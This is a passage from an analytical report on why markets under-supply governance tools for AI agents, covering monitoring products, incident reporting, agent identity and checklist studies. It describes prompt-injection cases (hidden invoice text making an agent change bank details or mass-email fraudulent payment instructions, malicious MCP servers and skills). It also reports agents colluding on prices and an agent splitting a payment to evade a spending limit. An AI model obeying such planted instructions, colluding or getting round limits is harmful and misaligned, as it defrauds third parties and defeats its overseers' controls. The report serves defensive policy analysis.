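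The existing information-sharing agreement is weak evidence that companies would supply tools of this kind. In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) treats information-sharing and incident reporting as separate mechanisms with different purposes. It describes incident reports as typically going one way, from industry to an authority, within a set period after the event. A company can willingly exchange warnings with five others and still see no benefit in telling a regulator about its failures.

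Companies may care more about harm to outsiders than the example assumes, because a serious failure could damage the whole AI industry's reputation. Chan gives this as a reason they might pay for some systemic-risk tools. Suppose fear of a scandal raises each firm's gain from 0.5 to 1.5. The industry now gains 15, which is more than the tool's cost of 10, so the firms would buy it if they acted together. But no single firm gains enough to buy it alone, and each can free-ride because a better reputation for the industry also helps firms that did not pay. Experience in finance suggests that such fears may not be enough. Chan notes that the United States created its Financial Stability Oversight Council, which monitors risks to the whole financial system, only after the 2008 crisis.

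### Obstacles to particular tools

In the example, the only downside of a tool for the ten firms is its price. In practice, a tool can also embarrass the firm that builds it, drive away customers or reduce sales. Chan and colleagues discuss these obstacles separately for each tool.

A company that reports an incident may learn how to improve its product, but it also associates its name with unsafe agents. Since the whole industry benefits from the lessons and only the reporter is embarrassed, each company would prefer that others do the reporting. Confidential reporting, as in aviation, reduces the embarrassment but gives victims and courts less information, and Chan and colleagues expect that holding companies accountable will take some government involvement. Even if companies were willing to report, someone would have to filter out the convincing false reports that agents can write, and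 that work would grow with the number of agents.

Merchants have reasons to dislike rollbacks. If buyers' agents undo orders at unpredictable rates, a shop can't tell how much demand it has, and somebody has to review the requests. US card law settled a similar conflict in the consumer's favour. A law isn't always necessary, though, because merchants can charge more for reversible sales, as airlines do with refundable tickets. Pricing could also deal with the risk that an easy undo makes users careless. Chan and colleagues suggest offering rollbacks on insurance terms, so that a user pays a premium or bears part of each loss.

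User controls that customers want can reduce the provider's revenue. Chan and colleagues draw a comparison with social media, where many people might like to see fewer sensational posts. The large platforms have not offered them that choice, which could reduce time spent on the site and advertising income. An AI company could hesitate for the same reason to let users limit an agent's purchases or the advertisements it reads. The strength of this motive depends on how the company charges. OpenAI had a direct interest in more purchases while it charged for Instant Checkout sales, but it has less of one with ChatGPT Wallet, where it takes no cut.

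Chan and colleagues doubt that the market will provide enough oversight layers to meet society's needs, but they add that nobody knows what the right amount is. In theory, a company should add checks until the next one costs as much as the harm it prevents, but it can't apply that rule without estimating the harm. Extra checks also have drawbacks, because people ignore warnings that come too often and a more capable monitoring model is more expensive to run. A product with few checks therefore doesn't prove that the market has failed, since its users may have made a reasonable choice, at least where they alone bear the consequences.

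Agent IDs are hard to require on a service that also deals with ordinary software, because ordinary programs have no IDs and an agent might pass for one of them. A service that deals only with agents can turn away any visitor without an ID. Large companies may also prefer incompatible ID systems because these can shut competitors out, even though an ID that rivals' services do not recognise is less useful to everybody. Chan and colleagues liken this to a restaurant that can't transfer its profile from Yelp to Google.

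The commercial case for separate agent channels may be weakening. Chan and colleagues expected demand for them because agents struggled with websites designed for people, but warned that this reason might soon disappear. ChatGPT Wallet already sends agents through merchants' normal checkouts. If agents can use ordinary websites well enough, a website has to offer them something extra, such as faster service, to draw them to a separate channel that it can close in an emergency.

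Demand for certification varies with the customer. Governments and hospitals already have to meet quality standards for much of their software, so they are likely to want certified agents. The price may deter other buyers. To verify some claims, such as that nobody has hijacked an agent, an inspector has to read the agent's logs, which may contain private data.

### Who pays to check agents' work?

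*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models an economy in which AI performs tasks ever more cheaply while checking the results still takes human time. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) A firm checks a task only if the check is worth more to the firm than it costs. Suppose a check costs 6 and prevents an expected loss of 10, of which 4 would fall on the firm and 6 on other people. The firm is 2 better off if it skips the check, but other people are 6 worse off. Catalini and colleagues call the accumulated harm from unchecked work a "Trojan Horse" externality, because the output looks productive while its defects stay hidden.

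They also argue that the market provides too few verification tools, such as test suites and registries of past failures, because so much of the benefit goes to people who did not pay for them. Yet their own model gives companies a strong reason to collect failure records. In it, the cost of checking a task is

cost = (w × t) / (S × χ(K))

where w is the wage of the person who checks, t is how long it takes to learn whether the task succeeded, S is the checker's expertise, and χ is a factor that increases with K, the record of earlier checks and disputes. If a larger record doubles χ, the cost of checking halves. A payment company that has handled chargebacks for years can judge an odd transaction faster than a newcomer. Catalini and colleagues accordingly advise investors to look for businesses with such records, and they expect profits to move towards companies that can verify agents' work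 or insure its results.

These claims are compatible if companies collect the records but refuse to share them. Suppose that the leading firm checks a payment for 2 cents and its rivals for 4, and that pooling their records would let everyone do it for 1. The leader would save a cent per payment but lose its 2-cent advantage. It may well keep its records private, leaving its rivals to go on making mistakes that it already knows how to catch. Paying companies to collect more records would not solve this. They would need a reason to share what they have and common formats for sharing it. Catalini and colleagues want policy to require such formats in critical sectors. The paper is a theoretical model and does not estimate how much checking is missing.

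### Does the least secure firm decide everyone's safety?

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues apply the public-good argument to security among interacting agents. They expect companies to invest too little in monitoring and audits, because a company that invests pays the full cost while most of the benefit goes to others. The paper, revised since 2025, illustrates this with simulated markets in which AI agents fixed prices together. Written instructions meant to constrain the agents had no measurable effect, but enforced rules with penalties reduced the collusion. This is good evidence that instructions alone can fail to restrain agents, but it is little evidence of how much companies would spend on a shared tool.

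Schroeder de Witt and colleagues add that the security of the whole network may depend on its least secure part. A single MCP server with malicious tool descriptions can compromise every agent that connects to it. They infer that compliance by the largest companies is not enough, and that voluntary frameworks are unlikely to give adequate protection.

Weakest-link systems, however, create different incentives from ordinary public goods. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), by the economist Hal Varian, distinguishes systems whose reliability depends on everyone's total effort from those that depend on the smallest or the best effort. Suppose each of ten firms can vet its MCP servers at a cost of 1 a year, and each saves 3 when all ten do.

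- If total effort matters, each firm's vetting is worth 0.3 to every firm. A firm that stops saves 1 and loses 0.3, so it stops, and the others have the same reason to stop.
- If the smallest effort matters, a firm that stops while the others continue saves 1 and loses the whole 3. It has every reason to carry on.

When security is strictly as strong as its weakest link, no firm is protected unless all of them take part, so free riding is not the problem. Ten firms that would all suffer from an attack and trust each other's vetting could manage with a voluntary agreement. Expecting voluntary frameworks to fail requires the further assumption that someone will not take part.

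With many firms, it is safe to assume that at least one will fail to vet its servers. If each firm independently has a 95% chance of vetting them, the chance that all do so is about 60% for ten firms and less than 1% for a hundred. Anyone can run an MCP server, and a careless operator may lose nothing when an attack passes through it. For that operator, vetting is extra work that benefits only outsiders, and an agreement among large companies does not change this.

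Real networks are less strict than the model, because a company can protect itself, whatever the others do, by refusing to connect to servers it hasn't vetted. *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks* (2008) studies a similar situation, in which an infection spreads between computers and each owner decides whether to pay for protection. Under some conditions the owners free ride, while under others a few owners invest and make the network safer, but not by enough to make protection worth its price to the next owner, so adoption stalls.

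The quality of the protection also matters in that model. If it is poor, an infection can spread even to owners who have paid for protection. As it improves, some owners stop paying and rely on those who still do. Agent security could develop in the same way. While filters against malicious instructions remain unreliable, a company's safety depends heavily on its neighbours, and the difficulty is getting enough of them to install filters at the same time. A very reliable filter would be easier to sell to the first companies, but as they made the network safer, the remaining companies would have less reason to buy one.

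## Which governance tools does the market supply?

Some tools for governing agents do earn money, because companies pay for those that protect their own business. Palo Alto Networks, a large US security company, has contracts worth $170 million a year for Prisma AIRS, its product for protecting AI systems, according to *Palo Alto Networks erreicht mit Prisma AIRS schon 170 Mio. USD* (2026). Other companies sell software that logs what agents do, controls their access or collects evidence for auditors, and a few give such software away. Nearly all of this software serves the company that runs the agents, and outsiders benefit when they want the same protection.

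### What companies buy for their own agents

A logging product records the steps of an agent's run, such as model requests and tool calls, and how long each took. Engineers use the record to find out why an agent failed. An evaluation product gives the agent test tasks and scores the results. Some products do both. Braintrust, for example, lets developers turn a failure in live use into a test for the next version. The buyer is usually the company that builds or runs the agent, and it wants fewer failures and lower bills. Some of these products also track what each model request costs.

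*AI Agent Observability, Evaluation & Governance*, a survey of more than 90 companies, puts the price of Datadog's service for monitoring language models at $20,000 to more than $100,000 a year. Companies with the staff to run their own software can use Langfuse for free, and its developer also sells a version with more features. The survey cites 2025 figures showing that 52% of organisations tested agents on prepared tasks and 37% evaluated them in live use. Speed is one obstacle to live evaluation. If a check takes 500 milliseconds and the agent must answer within 200, the company can check the answer only after the user has received it.

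Identity and access products treat an agent somewhat like an employee. A company using them gives the agent an account, names a person responsible for it and limits the systems it can enter. Companies pay for this because an attacker who hijacks an agent gains all of the agent's access. Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* points out that these products control what an agent can reach but not what it does with that access.

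Okta's results show that there is demand for tools to govern agents, but that it is at an early stage. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, one of the 100 largest US companies committed several million dollars to Okta for AI Agents, according to MarketBeat's *What Okta (OKTA) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*. The number of customers for Okta's AI products more than doubled. Yet the chief executive, Todd McKinnon, said the agent business was not yet material to Okta's results, which included total revenue of $834 million that quarter. He expects the business to grow large enough for Okta to disclose its size in the next fiscal year. Okta also gives customers of its single sign-on service a tool that connects agents to business applications at no extra charge, presumably because it makes the main service more attractive.

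Runtime security products watch an agent while it works and can stop it. Sundaram, who runs Akamai's security business, gives an example in *Our Vision for Securing the AI Agents Your Business Builds*. An agent that only needs to read supplier records also has permission to change them. An invoice arrives with an instruction to update a supplier's bank details. The agent obeys, and the next payment goes to the wrong account. Akamai's product, which goes on sale in the first quarter of 2027, is meant to flag the unnecessary permission in advance and detect the misuse as it happens. According to Akamai's *Agent Security*, the product starts in a read-only mode that cannot disrupt a working system, and customers choose which agents it may block. Customers have a reason to pay for it because they would lose the misdirected money.

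AIR Security sells a firewall that checks agents' add-ons, such as MCP servers and plugins, for malicious instructions and excessive permissions (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*). A careless operator of an MCP server will not pay for this vetting, but the companies that connect to the server might.

Customers also buy security to use agents more widely. Metano (2026), a startup that finds a company's agents and blocks dangerous actions, quotes the security chief of one customer, Sigmoid. He says the product lets Sigmoid adopt AI across the business and still meet the security standards its clients expect. Because Sigmoid wants to keep those clients, they get some protection from a product they did not buy, but people who don't do business with Sigmoid have no such influence on it.

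Compliance software checks a company's use of AI against laws, industry standards and the company's own rules, and collects the evidence. Akamai's product, for instance, records what it blocked and which risks the customer knowingly accepted, so that the customer's leadership and auditors can review them. Companies buy this software to avoid fines, pass audits and reassure clients. Anaconda, which sells a platform for AI development, bought the startup Enkrypt AI in August 2026 to add compliance features, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026).

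Part of this demand depends on legal deadlines, which can change. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) cited EU duties for high-risk AI that were due to start in August 2026. The EU has since postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A company that was buying software only to meet the August 2026 deadline can now wait.

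### Sales, investment and forecasts

The $170 million from Prisma AIRS is the largest of these sales figures, but it is small for its seller, Palo Alto Networks. The company reported annual recurring revenue of $9.73 billion from its newer security products at the end of October 2026, more than fifty times as much. Prisma AIRS also protects AI systems in general, so some of the $170 million probably has little to do with agents. Sales appear to be growing quickly. Alspach (2026), in *5 Takeaways On Palo Alto Networks’ $4.5B Acquisition Deal, AI Growth*, reported that the chief executive, Nikesh Arora, described unprecedented growth in AI security.

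A company may buy software to control its own agents, or it may buy better defences because attackers now use agents, and the two kinds of spending are easy to confuse. Shares in Palo Alto Networks nearly doubled in 2026 as powerful models raised demand for defences against these attackers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Palo Alto Networks beats quarterly estimates on AI demand, continues acquisition spree*. The company also paid $25 billion for CyberArk, which sells identity security. Little of that price is evidence about agent governance, because CyberArk already had a large business protecting the accounts of people and ordinary machines.

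Purchases of specialised startups are better evidence, though the sums are much smaller. SailPoint, another identity company, bought the agent security startup Entro for a reported $200 million, according to Deutscher (2026), in *SailPoint acquires AI agent security startup Entro for reported $200M*. Investors have also been active. Between 3 September and 19 November 2026, four startups announced a total of $108 million in funding:

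- AIR Security announced $50 million.
- Rein Security raised $25 million, as reported by Wheatley (2026), in *Rein Security raises $25M to rein in insecure AI agents*.
- Opsin (2026), which monitors whether agents stay within their intended purpose, raised $21 million.
- Metano raised $12 million.

Funding shows that investors expect sales, but those sales may not have happened yet. It is good evidence that some people will pay to develop governance tools, but weaker evidence of how many companies use them.

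Vendors have reason to exaggerate demand for these products. Okta's statements give different impressions in different settings. Alspach (2026), in *Okta Sees 'Breakout Quarter' With Partners Amid Agentic Identity Push*, reported from an interview with McKinnon that demand for help deploying agents securely was surging. But on the earnings call, where investors would hold him to his words, McKinnon said that "the momentum is really not from the AI products."

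Forecasts deserve even more suspicion. *AI Agent Observability, Evaluation & Governance* values the enterprise AI governance market at $2.2 billion in 2025 and forecasts $9.5 billion for 2035. It also estimates that "guardian agents", AI agents that supervise other agents, will be a $20–30 billion opportunity by 2035. That figure combines a prediction by the research firm Gartner that guardian agents will have 10–15% of the agent market in 2030 with a forecast of $199 billion for the whole agent market in 2035. If both estimates were right, one kind of governance product would be worth two or three times as much as the entire governance market. The estimates may use different definitions, but an investor could not rely on either.

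Forrester polled 47 technology vendors in February 2026 about "agent control planes", systems for managing agents from several suppliers. According to its *Agent Control Planes Still Need A Robust Standards Stack* (2026), 92% had put a named manager or team in charge of such features, while 40% said customers were asking for them. The poll relied on vendors' accounts of their own customers, but it suggests that most vendors were building for demand they had not yet seen.

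### Tools that companies give away

Microsoft released its Agent Governance Toolkit on 2 April 2026 under a licence that lets anyone use and change it for free. A developer connects the toolkit to an agent and writes rules, such as a ban on deleting files. Before each action, the toolkit checks it against the rules, allows or blocks it, and makes a record. The check runs in ordinary code and takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. The toolkit also includes agent identities, circuit breakers and an emergency stop.

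The toolkit works with agent software from Microsoft's competitors, including OpenAI, and users can run it on any cloud or entirely offline, but Microsoft can still profit from it. Microsoft presents the toolkit as a companion to its Agent Framework, a free product for building agents that customers can run on a Microsoft hosting service. Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents* describes three ways to deploy the toolkit on Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. If a cautious company agrees to use agents because it can now control them, some of the computing may well run on Azure, which would make the toolkit a complement, as MCP is.

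*Agent Governance Toolkit*, an assessment by the consultancy Rubinlake, found that one person was doing most of the work on Microsoft's free tool and that 265 reported issues were open. Microsoft said at the release that it hoped to hand the project to a foundation, but it had not done so by the time of the assessment. About 6,180 people had bookmarked the project on the code-sharing site GitHub, yet Rubinlake found no published example of a company using it in production. Independent testers had also listed 15 ways to get around its controls. These problems are common in young software, and a foundation could help with some of them. For now, users depend on Microsoft's continued interest and on very few people to maintain the tool.

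Using the toolkit costs money too. Changing a rule means editing a file, testing it and installing the new version, so compliance staff and lawyers depend on engineers. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* warns that if a developer forgets to load any rules, the toolkit allows every action, and the control screen may still show the agent as "governed".

Firms may not fund a tool whose benefits go mostly to outsiders. If a tool costs 10 and ten firms would each gain only 0.5 from it, they will not pay for it. If a sponsor pays instead, each firm will use the tool as long as installing and running it costs that firm less than 0.5. Those remaining costs may still be enough to put the firms off.

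AI laboratories give away tools for testing models. When OpenAI released its Evals software alongside GPT-4 in March 2023, it offered priority access to the model to developers whose tests it accepted. This gave OpenAI tests of its own products from people it did not have to employ. Anthropic's Petri, released in 2025, uses one AI model to probe another in simulated conversations and a third to score the results. Outside researchers can use it to find faults in models from Anthropic and its competitors. These tools help people test a model before they rely on it, but they do not monitor agents that companies are already running.

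### A bank that logs everything

Suppose a bank logs every action of its own agents. One agent reads invoices, looks up contacts and sends emails. A thief sends an invoice with hidden text instructing the agent to email everyone in the bank's address book with new bank details for a well-known software supplier. The agent does so. One of the 200 recipients is a building contractor that uses a different bank. It trusts the email because it came from a real bank's address, and it pays the thief $30,000.

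The first bank's log might contain these entries:

| Time | What the agent tried to do | Decision under the bank's rules |
|---|---|---|
| 09:02:10 | Open invoice 4417 | Allowed |
| 09:02:14 | Read the address book | Allowed |
| 09:02:15 to 09:03:40 | Send an email to each of 200 addresses | Allowed 200 times |

Microsoft's toolkit checks an agent's actions one at a time, and Microsoft admits that it can therefore miss harm caused by a combination of permitted actions. In Microsoft's example, an agent with permission to read a database and post messages could publish the customer list without breaking any rule.

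Once somebody at the bank notices the burst of emails, the bank can use the log to see which agent sent them and who received them, and to trace the instruction to the invoice. It can then take away the agent's access to the address book, cap the number of actions in each task and search other invoices for the same hidden text. But the log does not show what the recipients did next, so the bank may never learn about the $30,000. Microsoft's toolkit, for example, records what an agent attempted and whether the rules allowed it, but does not check the effect in the outside world.

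The contractor has only an email and a missing payment. It cannot tell that an AI agent wrote the email, or that 199 other firms received the same one. It may suspect its software supplier or its own staff before it suspects the bank. Even if it complains to the bank, it can see the log only if the bank agrees or a court orders access.

A regulator is in a similar position. It may have the power to demand the record, but it needs a reason to ask or a rule that requires the bank to report this kind of event. Another bank that uses the same invoice agent may receive the thief's next invoice, and because the first bank's log gives it no warning, it finds out when its own agent starts sending emails.

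The first bank could easily warn everyone, but the warning would reveal that its agent had helped a thief. If the contractor sued, its lawyers could also use the log against the bank. A bank that worries about this may prefer to fix the agent quietly and delete the log as soon as the law permits.

### Where commercial supply stops

Vendors have a strong incentive to cover all of a customer's agents. Sundaram criticises the controls built into agent platforms because they do not detect agents that a company runs elsewhere. Akamai plans to keep one record for each agent, so that a customer can recognise an agent first seen on an employee's laptop when it later gains access to important systems. This record would span one company's computers, but it would not let the contractor in the example look up the bank's agent.

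Customers themselves can also have a poor view of agents they use but didn't build. Forrester notes that they may receive claims about how such an agent behaves without any evidence of how it reaches its decisions. Vendors could offer better evidence if enough customers refused to buy without it.

Many failures that today's products miss are still commercial opportunities. Forrester describes an agent that gets around a company's limit of $1,000 per payment by splitting a $5,000 payment into five parts. No vendor fully solves problems of this kind, but some already tie payments to an invoice number and allow only one payment per invoice. The company loses money if its spending limit fails, so it will pay for a better control. Forrester also imagines five agents from one company that each obey a limit of one message a day but contact the same customer on the same day, so the customer receives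 five messages. The company has good reason to fix this because it could lose the customer.

Now suppose the five agents belong to five different companies. The person still receives five messages, but each company has kept to its own limit. No company loses enough to justify paying for a system that counts messages across all five. Such a system might be no harder to write than one for a single company, but it would need access to every company's records and would have no obvious buyer.

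Runtime security enforces the rules that the customer chooses. Microsoft's toolkit could stop an agent from sending thousands of requests to someone else's website as easily as it stops one from deleting files. But the customer wants to keep its own files, while a limit on requests might only slow its agent down. The website's owner would want that limit but can't set it, because the customer controls the toolkit. Where both want the same rule, such as protection against hijacking, the customer's purchase also protects the website.

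Vendors see more than any one customer does, and they sometimes publish what they find. Opsin reports that 93% of the misaligned tools it found connected to customers' agents had unrestricted access to the systems behind them, and that only 1 in 200 required human approval. These figures help Opsin sell its product without identifying any customer. A security vendor that finds a malicious MCP server at one company can block it for all its other customers, which gives them a limited form of monitoring across firms. Other companies may get no warning, since early warnings are part of what the vendor's customers pay for. Customers will usually be reluctant to let the vendor name them in a public report about an agent that went wrong.

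## What is missing, and how well is the gap measured?

Sales figures don't cover tools that nobody sells, so researchers looking for missing governance tools have to list what ought to exist and check for each item. The most ambitious attempt found less than a fifth of the items on its list, though the list is questionable and the exact figure deserves little trust. Other reviews from 2026 support the narrower conclusion that companies can get reasonable tools for monitoring their own agents, but tools for tracing and reporting problems that cross from one company to another are mostly immature or missing.

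### A checklist of 64 functions

OpenClaw is free software for running AI agents, with an estimated two million or more monthly users. Its agents run separately on their owners' computers and cloud accounts. They can add abilities, called skills, from ClawHub, a public marketplace, and many have accounts on Moltbook, an agent social network that Meta bought in March 2026. No company directs all these agents, so OpenClaw is a good case for studying which governance tools appear without a central planner. In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) looked for such tools in public evidence up to March 2026.

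The checklist comes from Talcott Parsons, a twentieth-century American sociologist. He argued that every lasting society has to obtain resources, pursue shared goals, hold its members together and preserve its values. Ruan splits each of these tasks into four, which gives sixteen institutions, including a legislature, a court system and a body that certifies agents. Ruan then asks four yes-or-no questions about each institution:

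- Does it have the technical infrastructure it needs?
- Does it have mechanisms that actually do the work?
- Does it coordinate with the other institutions?
- Do its operations follow written values or principles?

Sixteen institutions with four questions each make 64 functions. A function counts as present only if it has a published specification or dedicated infrastructure, somebody has used it, and it serves governance specifically. A general discussion forum therefore does not count as a legislature, even if people use it to argue about rules.

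OpenClaw enforces its rules by checking skills with VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware, and automatically hiding a skill after three strikes. Ruan scores this enforcement institution two out of four. The answers are yes on infrastructure and working mechanisms, but no on coordination, because enforcement has no link to a court or to any financial penalty, and no on principles, because no rule sets how a penalty should match the offence. The score was open to dispute, since one of the two people who scored the checklist thought the link between VirusTotal and ClawHub might be an early form of coordination.

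Ruan found 12 of the 64 functions, or 19%. Nine institutions had infrastructure and three had working mechanisms, but none coordinated with another or followed written principles. The economic institutions had 5 of their 16 functions. The institutions meant to preserve values had only 1, which was Moltbook itself, as a place where agents might develop norms.

### How far to trust the 19%

Ruan describes 19% as both the most that OpenClaw has and a lower bound. The paper's sensitivity test shows that it cannot be the maximum. The scorers identified eight doubtful functions. Counting all eight as absent gives 17%, and counting them as present gives 30%. Two of the functions added in the higher count concern coordination, so the finding of no coordination at all depends on how one reads the evidence, although Ruan says it holds under both counts.

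The scoring is also inconsistent. MoltDAO, a system in which people and agents vote on proposals, received a yes for infrastructure although it was a project from a short programming contest, with no record of sustained use. One passage of the paper gives the legislature no points, while the results table gives it one for MoltDAO. Ruan reports strong agreement between the scorers, with a kappa of 0.82. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. But if the scorers initially disagreed on all eight doubtful functions, as the paper suggests, kappa would be about 0.65.

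Correcting these errors would change the total by a few functions, and most of the list would still be missing. Whether the list is right matters more. Every function counts equally, so the lack of a court for agents lowers the score as much as the lack of identity checks. Yet agents belong to people, who can already go to ordinary courts. To illustrate the lack of a court, Ruan notes that agents had no appeals process after an unsecured database at Moltbook exposed 1.5 million access keys. Securing the database, which companies have known how to do for decades, would have helped the agents' owners much more than an appeals process.

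Ruan acknowledges that the checklist is a way of organising ideas and that other social theories would produce different lists. Critics of Parsons object that his approach favours stability over change and can present the interests of dominant groups as neutral requirements. The approach also assumes that the parts of a society tend to fit together, but some people will build agents to exploit whatever institutions they find.

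Ruan also has a stake in the answer, as a member of the NetX Foundation. NetX's *VIII. The Social Layer*, part of an undated white paper, promotes a platform and a digital token organised around the same sixteen institutions. NetX claims that its framework is the first to cover all four of Parsons's tasks and that competitors cover at most one. This gives NetX a reason to favour a checklist that its own product fully meets. The evidence is public, so others could repeat the count, but for now the study is a single-author preprint.

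### Did the market cause the pattern?

Ruan also looks beyond OpenClaw, at payment protocols, wallets, job markets for agents, social networks and early voting systems. These tools include x402, MCP, A2A and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), which helps agents find and identify each other across the internet. Ruan matches each group of tools to the institutions it serves but does not score it on the 64 questions, so we can't compare a percentage with OpenClaw's 19%. The tools again serve economic functions well, but none of the protocols supplies a constitution, a court or continuous monitoring of whether agents keep to human values. Ruan concludes that dozens of independent teams left the same gap because filling it brings in no immediate revenue.

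However, x402, MCP, A2A and ANP already count towards OpenClaw's score as infrastructure for its economic institutions, so these protocols are not new evidence. Ruan concedes elsewhere in the paper that systems connected by shared protocols are not independent cases. The survey also leaves out the platforms companies use to run agents internally, such as Microsoft's and Amazon's, even though nearly all the governance software on sale is for companies running their own agents.

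The explanation is plausible because it fits the theory that nobody buys tools whose benefits go to outsiders, but Ruan does not test it. The same pattern could appear because the field is young. OpenClaw became public in late 2025, and MCP was only about sixteen months old when Ruan did the count. Courts and constitutions usually take longer to develop than payment software. Some of the missing functions are also very hard to build, and others may have had no users yet. A proper test would compare tools that are equally old and difficult to build but differ in whether their builders can earn money from them. Researchers could also follow a neglected tool after a grant or a new law gave somebody a reason to pay for it.

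One of Ruan's own cases suggests that revenue and governance sometimes go together. Virtuals Protocol runs a network where agents provide services to one another. Participants stake money, vote and face penalties, and Ruan considers this the most complete governance experiment in the survey. Participants presumably accept these rules to protect their own money, as a company does when it buys a firewall.

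### What developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) has better-checked evidence on the narrower question of what developers tell the public about their agents. A team led by the University of Cambridge examined 30 widely used products. Seven experts looked up 45 facts about each, 1,350 in all, and at least one other expert reviewed every entry, according to the index's *Further Details*. They had to settle only 37 entries by discussion. The paper appeared in the proceedings of FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

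Of the 30 agents, 25 had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no information about testing by third parties, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI agents* (2026). The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* adds that only four had formal safety and evaluation documents about the agent itself. Many agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which publish safety information about their models. But a company that builds an agent on such a model gives it tools and permissions, and the model's safety report may cover little of what the agent does with them.

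The Index measures disclosure, so it cannot show how many agents went untested. A developer may test carefully and keep the results private. But a private test is of little use to a shop deciding whether to admit an agent. The Index also found that developers share plenty of information about what their agents can do. We would expect this if developers publish what helps sales, but neither the Index nor Ruan tests that explanation.

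The Index does not confirm the 19% either, because it examines documents about products from identifiable companies, while Ruan examines the institutions of a loose community. Both find a shortage of safety evidence that outsiders can check, and the Index is the stronger source for that finding.

### Identity tools that do not connect

The evidence on agent identity points to many partial tools. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reviewed about 80 sources and rated ten standards and official documents. It rated only one of the ten, which covers two related systems called WIMSE and SPIFFE, as ready for production use. These systems check where and how a program is running, then give it a short-lived credential. The credential proves that a trusted program is connecting, but not what the program will do next.

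The hardest problem is delegation through several agents. Suppose a person authorises an agent to spend $60 on a charger, and the agent passes the search to a second agent, which uses a third to place the order. Each handover should pass on the same permissions or fewer, so the third agent can't spend more than $60. OAuth handles a single handover well, but Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard that lets the seller verify the whole chain back to the buyer.

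Companies also make little use of the identity tools they already have. In a survey that the review cites, only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as separate identities, and 45.6% ran them on shared access keys. If five agents share one key, nobody can tell from the key alone which of them deleted a file. The gap here is in adoption, which a company can fix on its own.

Agreement between companies is harder. Several vendors sell ways to issue or verify agent identities, but their products use incompatible formats and recognise different authorities. Communication protocols and credentials already exist, but agents lack credentials that strangers will accept. Promoters of new systems may describe the infrastructure itself as missing. For example, Chang (2026) lists identity and communication in *AWiki* as two essential kinds of infrastructure that agents lack. Chang started ANP and founded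 AWiki, which offers to supply both.

Parts of the April 2026 review are already out of date. For instance, it criticised how MCP handled permissions, but MCP's July revision brought the protocol closer to OAuth. That change does not solve the problem of long delegation chains.

### Reporting and monitoring across companies

Public databases of AI incidents have existed for years. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes three. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository accept reports from the public, and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, searches the news. All three will probably miss an incident that the news doesn't cover and nobody reports.

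The records are also hard to combine. The AI Incident Database includes events that nearly caused harm, whereas the OECD's definition requires actual harm. The database offers several classification schemes, but nobody has applied any of them to every entry. Sidhu and colleagues think several schemes can be useful, because one may sort incidents by cause and another by the harm they did. Conflicting definitions are worse, because they determine what a company has to report.

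There is no widely adopted system for collecting near misses with AI, although mature high-risk industries do this routinely. A near miss occurs when, for example, an agent tries to send a customer list to a stranger and a filter happens to stop it. The company learns that its filter worked, but other companies using the same agent, perhaps without the filter, don't find out about the attempt.

Such reports are needed even with automated monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. When the damage is spread thinly over many people, the company running the system may have no signal of it until someone outside complains.

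*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, explains where a company's control over agents ends. A company that runs every agent in an insurance-claims process can change or stop any of them. On a marketplace shared with other companies, it depends on common rules. On the open internet, no central authority governs the other agents. The report identifies gaps that neither single companies nor voluntary coalitions can close. Its analytical framework draws on existing research and conversations with people in industry, but it does not estimate how often failures cross the boundaries of a company's control.

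Cost explains part of the monitoring gap. In the opinion article *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) consider a bank whose agents verify new customers. Storing every model request, reasoning step and message between agents would become impractically expensive. Other companies would also hold some of the data and not share it. When software flags a possible problem, a person with the right expertise still has to review it.

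Better engineering can reduce some of these costs. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's real-time filters once added 23% to computing costs but now add about 1%, because a check that uses little compute covers all traffic and a more intensive one examines only what looks suspicious. Some monitoring that looked commercially unviable may therefore soon become affordable. Even with cheaper filters, companies would still need a shared record format, privacy rules and some reason to take part before one bank could see another's logs.

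These reviews agree that evidence about agents is scattered across companies. Their agreement is good evidence of where the gap lies, although they draw on overlapping research. But none of them counts the failures that better sharing would have prevented, so they are poor evidence of how much harm the gap does.

### What was in place during the incidents of 2026

Real incidents can show whether anyone needed the missing tools. In January 2026, outside researchers at Koi.ai found 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub that used the same controlling servers. The OpenClaw project responded by adding the VirusTotal scans and the rule for hiding skills. The scanning tool already existed, but the marketplace adopted it only after the attack.

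OpenClaw still had no way to keep the attacker out. Publishing a skill required only a GitHub account more than a week old, so the attacker could open another account and return. Publishers had put down no deposit, so the attacker also lost no money. Requiring a lasting identity or a deposit would have made publishing harder for honest developers, which may be why the open marketplace had required neither.

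Preventing the failure at Meta in March did not require shared infrastructure. An internal agent exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it, according to Srikumar and Nguyen. Meta had strong reasons to prevent this and controlled the systems involved. Faster monitoring or narrower permissions might have helped, and companies already sell both.

The July intrusion into Hugging Face is the clearest case of a missing connection between companies. Detection worked at both companies, but *Who Owns This Agent?* recounts that Hugging Face had no standard way to trace the attack to OpenAI and ask it to intervene.

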